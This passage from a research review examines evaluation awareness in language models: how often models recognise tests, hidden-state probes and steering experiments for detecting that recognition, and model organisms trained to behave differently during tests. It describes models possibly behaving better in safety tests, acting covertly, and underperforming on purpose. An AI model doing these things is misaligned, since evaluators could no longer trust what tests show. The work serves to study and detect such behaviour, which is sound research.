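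Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, so their results don't show how often models think about being tested when no one asks. They cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found much lower rates, below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The rates probably depend heavily on the kind of test, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

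Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding thoughts about being tested to the chain of thought, or removing them, changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found that such edits had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in it are only weakly related, but it studied the change in behaviour closely in only one model.

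*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". The problem is most serious in tests of safety, where a model may have a reason to behave better than usual. The paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. A model has less reason to change its answers in tests of ability, although Li and colleagues point out that models may underperform on purpose in those too.

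### Whether internal measures do better

Hidden states are closer to a model's processing than its text output is, but a measure based on them also needs evidence that it measures what its name suggests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, encountered several of the difficulties in establishing this when they looked inside six open models for signs that a model recognizes a test.

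They built a probe, a formula that reads one feature from a hidden state. They used 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except that one suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. If hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the hidden states for the two prompts in pair i, the average difference in a layer is

v = (1/16) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The probe then scores a new prompt by how far its hidden state lies along v. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated real users' prompts from honesty benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7.

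#### Failure on new data

The probe worked well in some layers and badly in others. In several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning the probe ranked positive examples below negative ones more often than above them. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results tends to make a probe look more reliable than it will be on new data.

The users' prompts and the benchmark questions also differed in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think their closely matched pairs kept the probe from relying on these differences. They also cite Devbunova's (2026) warning that such probes may respond to a prompt's format rather than to recognition of a test.

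A probe for instability could fail in the same way. If unstable answers happened to be longer in the probe's training data, the probe might learn to detect length and fail on short unstable answers. The meaning of an internal measure can also reverse from one model to another, as it did with Chain-of-Embedding.

#### Correlation and causation

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe predicted what the models wrote. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 0, for no sign that the model knew it was in a test, to 3, for a response that adapted to the test. The correlation between the probe's score and this rating was below 0.19 in every layer of every model. For four of the six models, random directions did at least as well. One reason may be that the ratings varied little, since at least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated 0.

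The researchers then steered four of the models, meaning they changed the hidden states directly. In the models with clear results, pushing the hidden states towards the evaluator side of v while the model wrote its response raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The direction could therefore affect what a model wrote, even though it barely predicted what the model wrote without steering.

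Steering also has limits as evidence. Some strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, so an effect may come partly from disrupting the model in general. Even an effect without this disruption would show only that the steering direction can influence the output, not that the model normally uses it.

StALT and the signal of Chen and colleagues both predict whether an answer is right, but that doesn't show that either one causes errors. Furuya and Tanimura changed the task and measured the effect on StALT. To find out whether the movement StALT measures causes errors, they would have to change the movement and measure the effect on the answer.

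#### Several explanations for one network

More than one internal description can fit the same outputs. Suppose a model's hidden state is a single number, h, and its output is 2h. When h goes from 3 to 5, the output goes from 6 to 10. If an engineer multiplies h by ten and makes the output 0.2 times the new value, the output still goes from 6 to 10, but the hidden state goes from 30 to 50, which is ten times as far.

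In many language models, each layer rescales the hidden state before using it, so the hidden states can all be made larger or smaller without changing the output. StALT adds up distances between hidden states, so it could take very different values in two models that give identical outputs. Its raw value therefore means little when comparing models. Comparing several answers from one model avoids this problem.

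Explanations of what a part of a network does can be just as uncertain. Suppose one neuron responds whenever a model multiplies and another responds whenever it is about to write an 8. Both respond at "7 × 12 =", so a researcher who looked only at that question could take either for the multiplication neuron. The researcher could tell them apart by trying 7 × 11, or by switching each neuron off and seeing what the model writes. Research on hidden states needs varied inputs as much as output tests do, but researchers can also intervene directly on the network.

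#### Testing a measure on planted instability

A good way to check a measure is to try it on a model that researchers have deliberately given the property it should detect. Researchers have already done this for test recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in ordinary use. Researchers used it to confirm that steering towards ordinary use reduced this behaviour.

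To test an internal measure of instability, researchers could train a model to switch abruptly between two calculations at known points in some of its answers, and to reach the same final answer whether or not it switches. A sound measure should detect those switches and report none in answers of similar length and difficulty that don't contain them. It should then do the same on a second model that researchers didn't use to design the measure. Researchers could also run output measures on the same answers to find out how many of the switches they miss.
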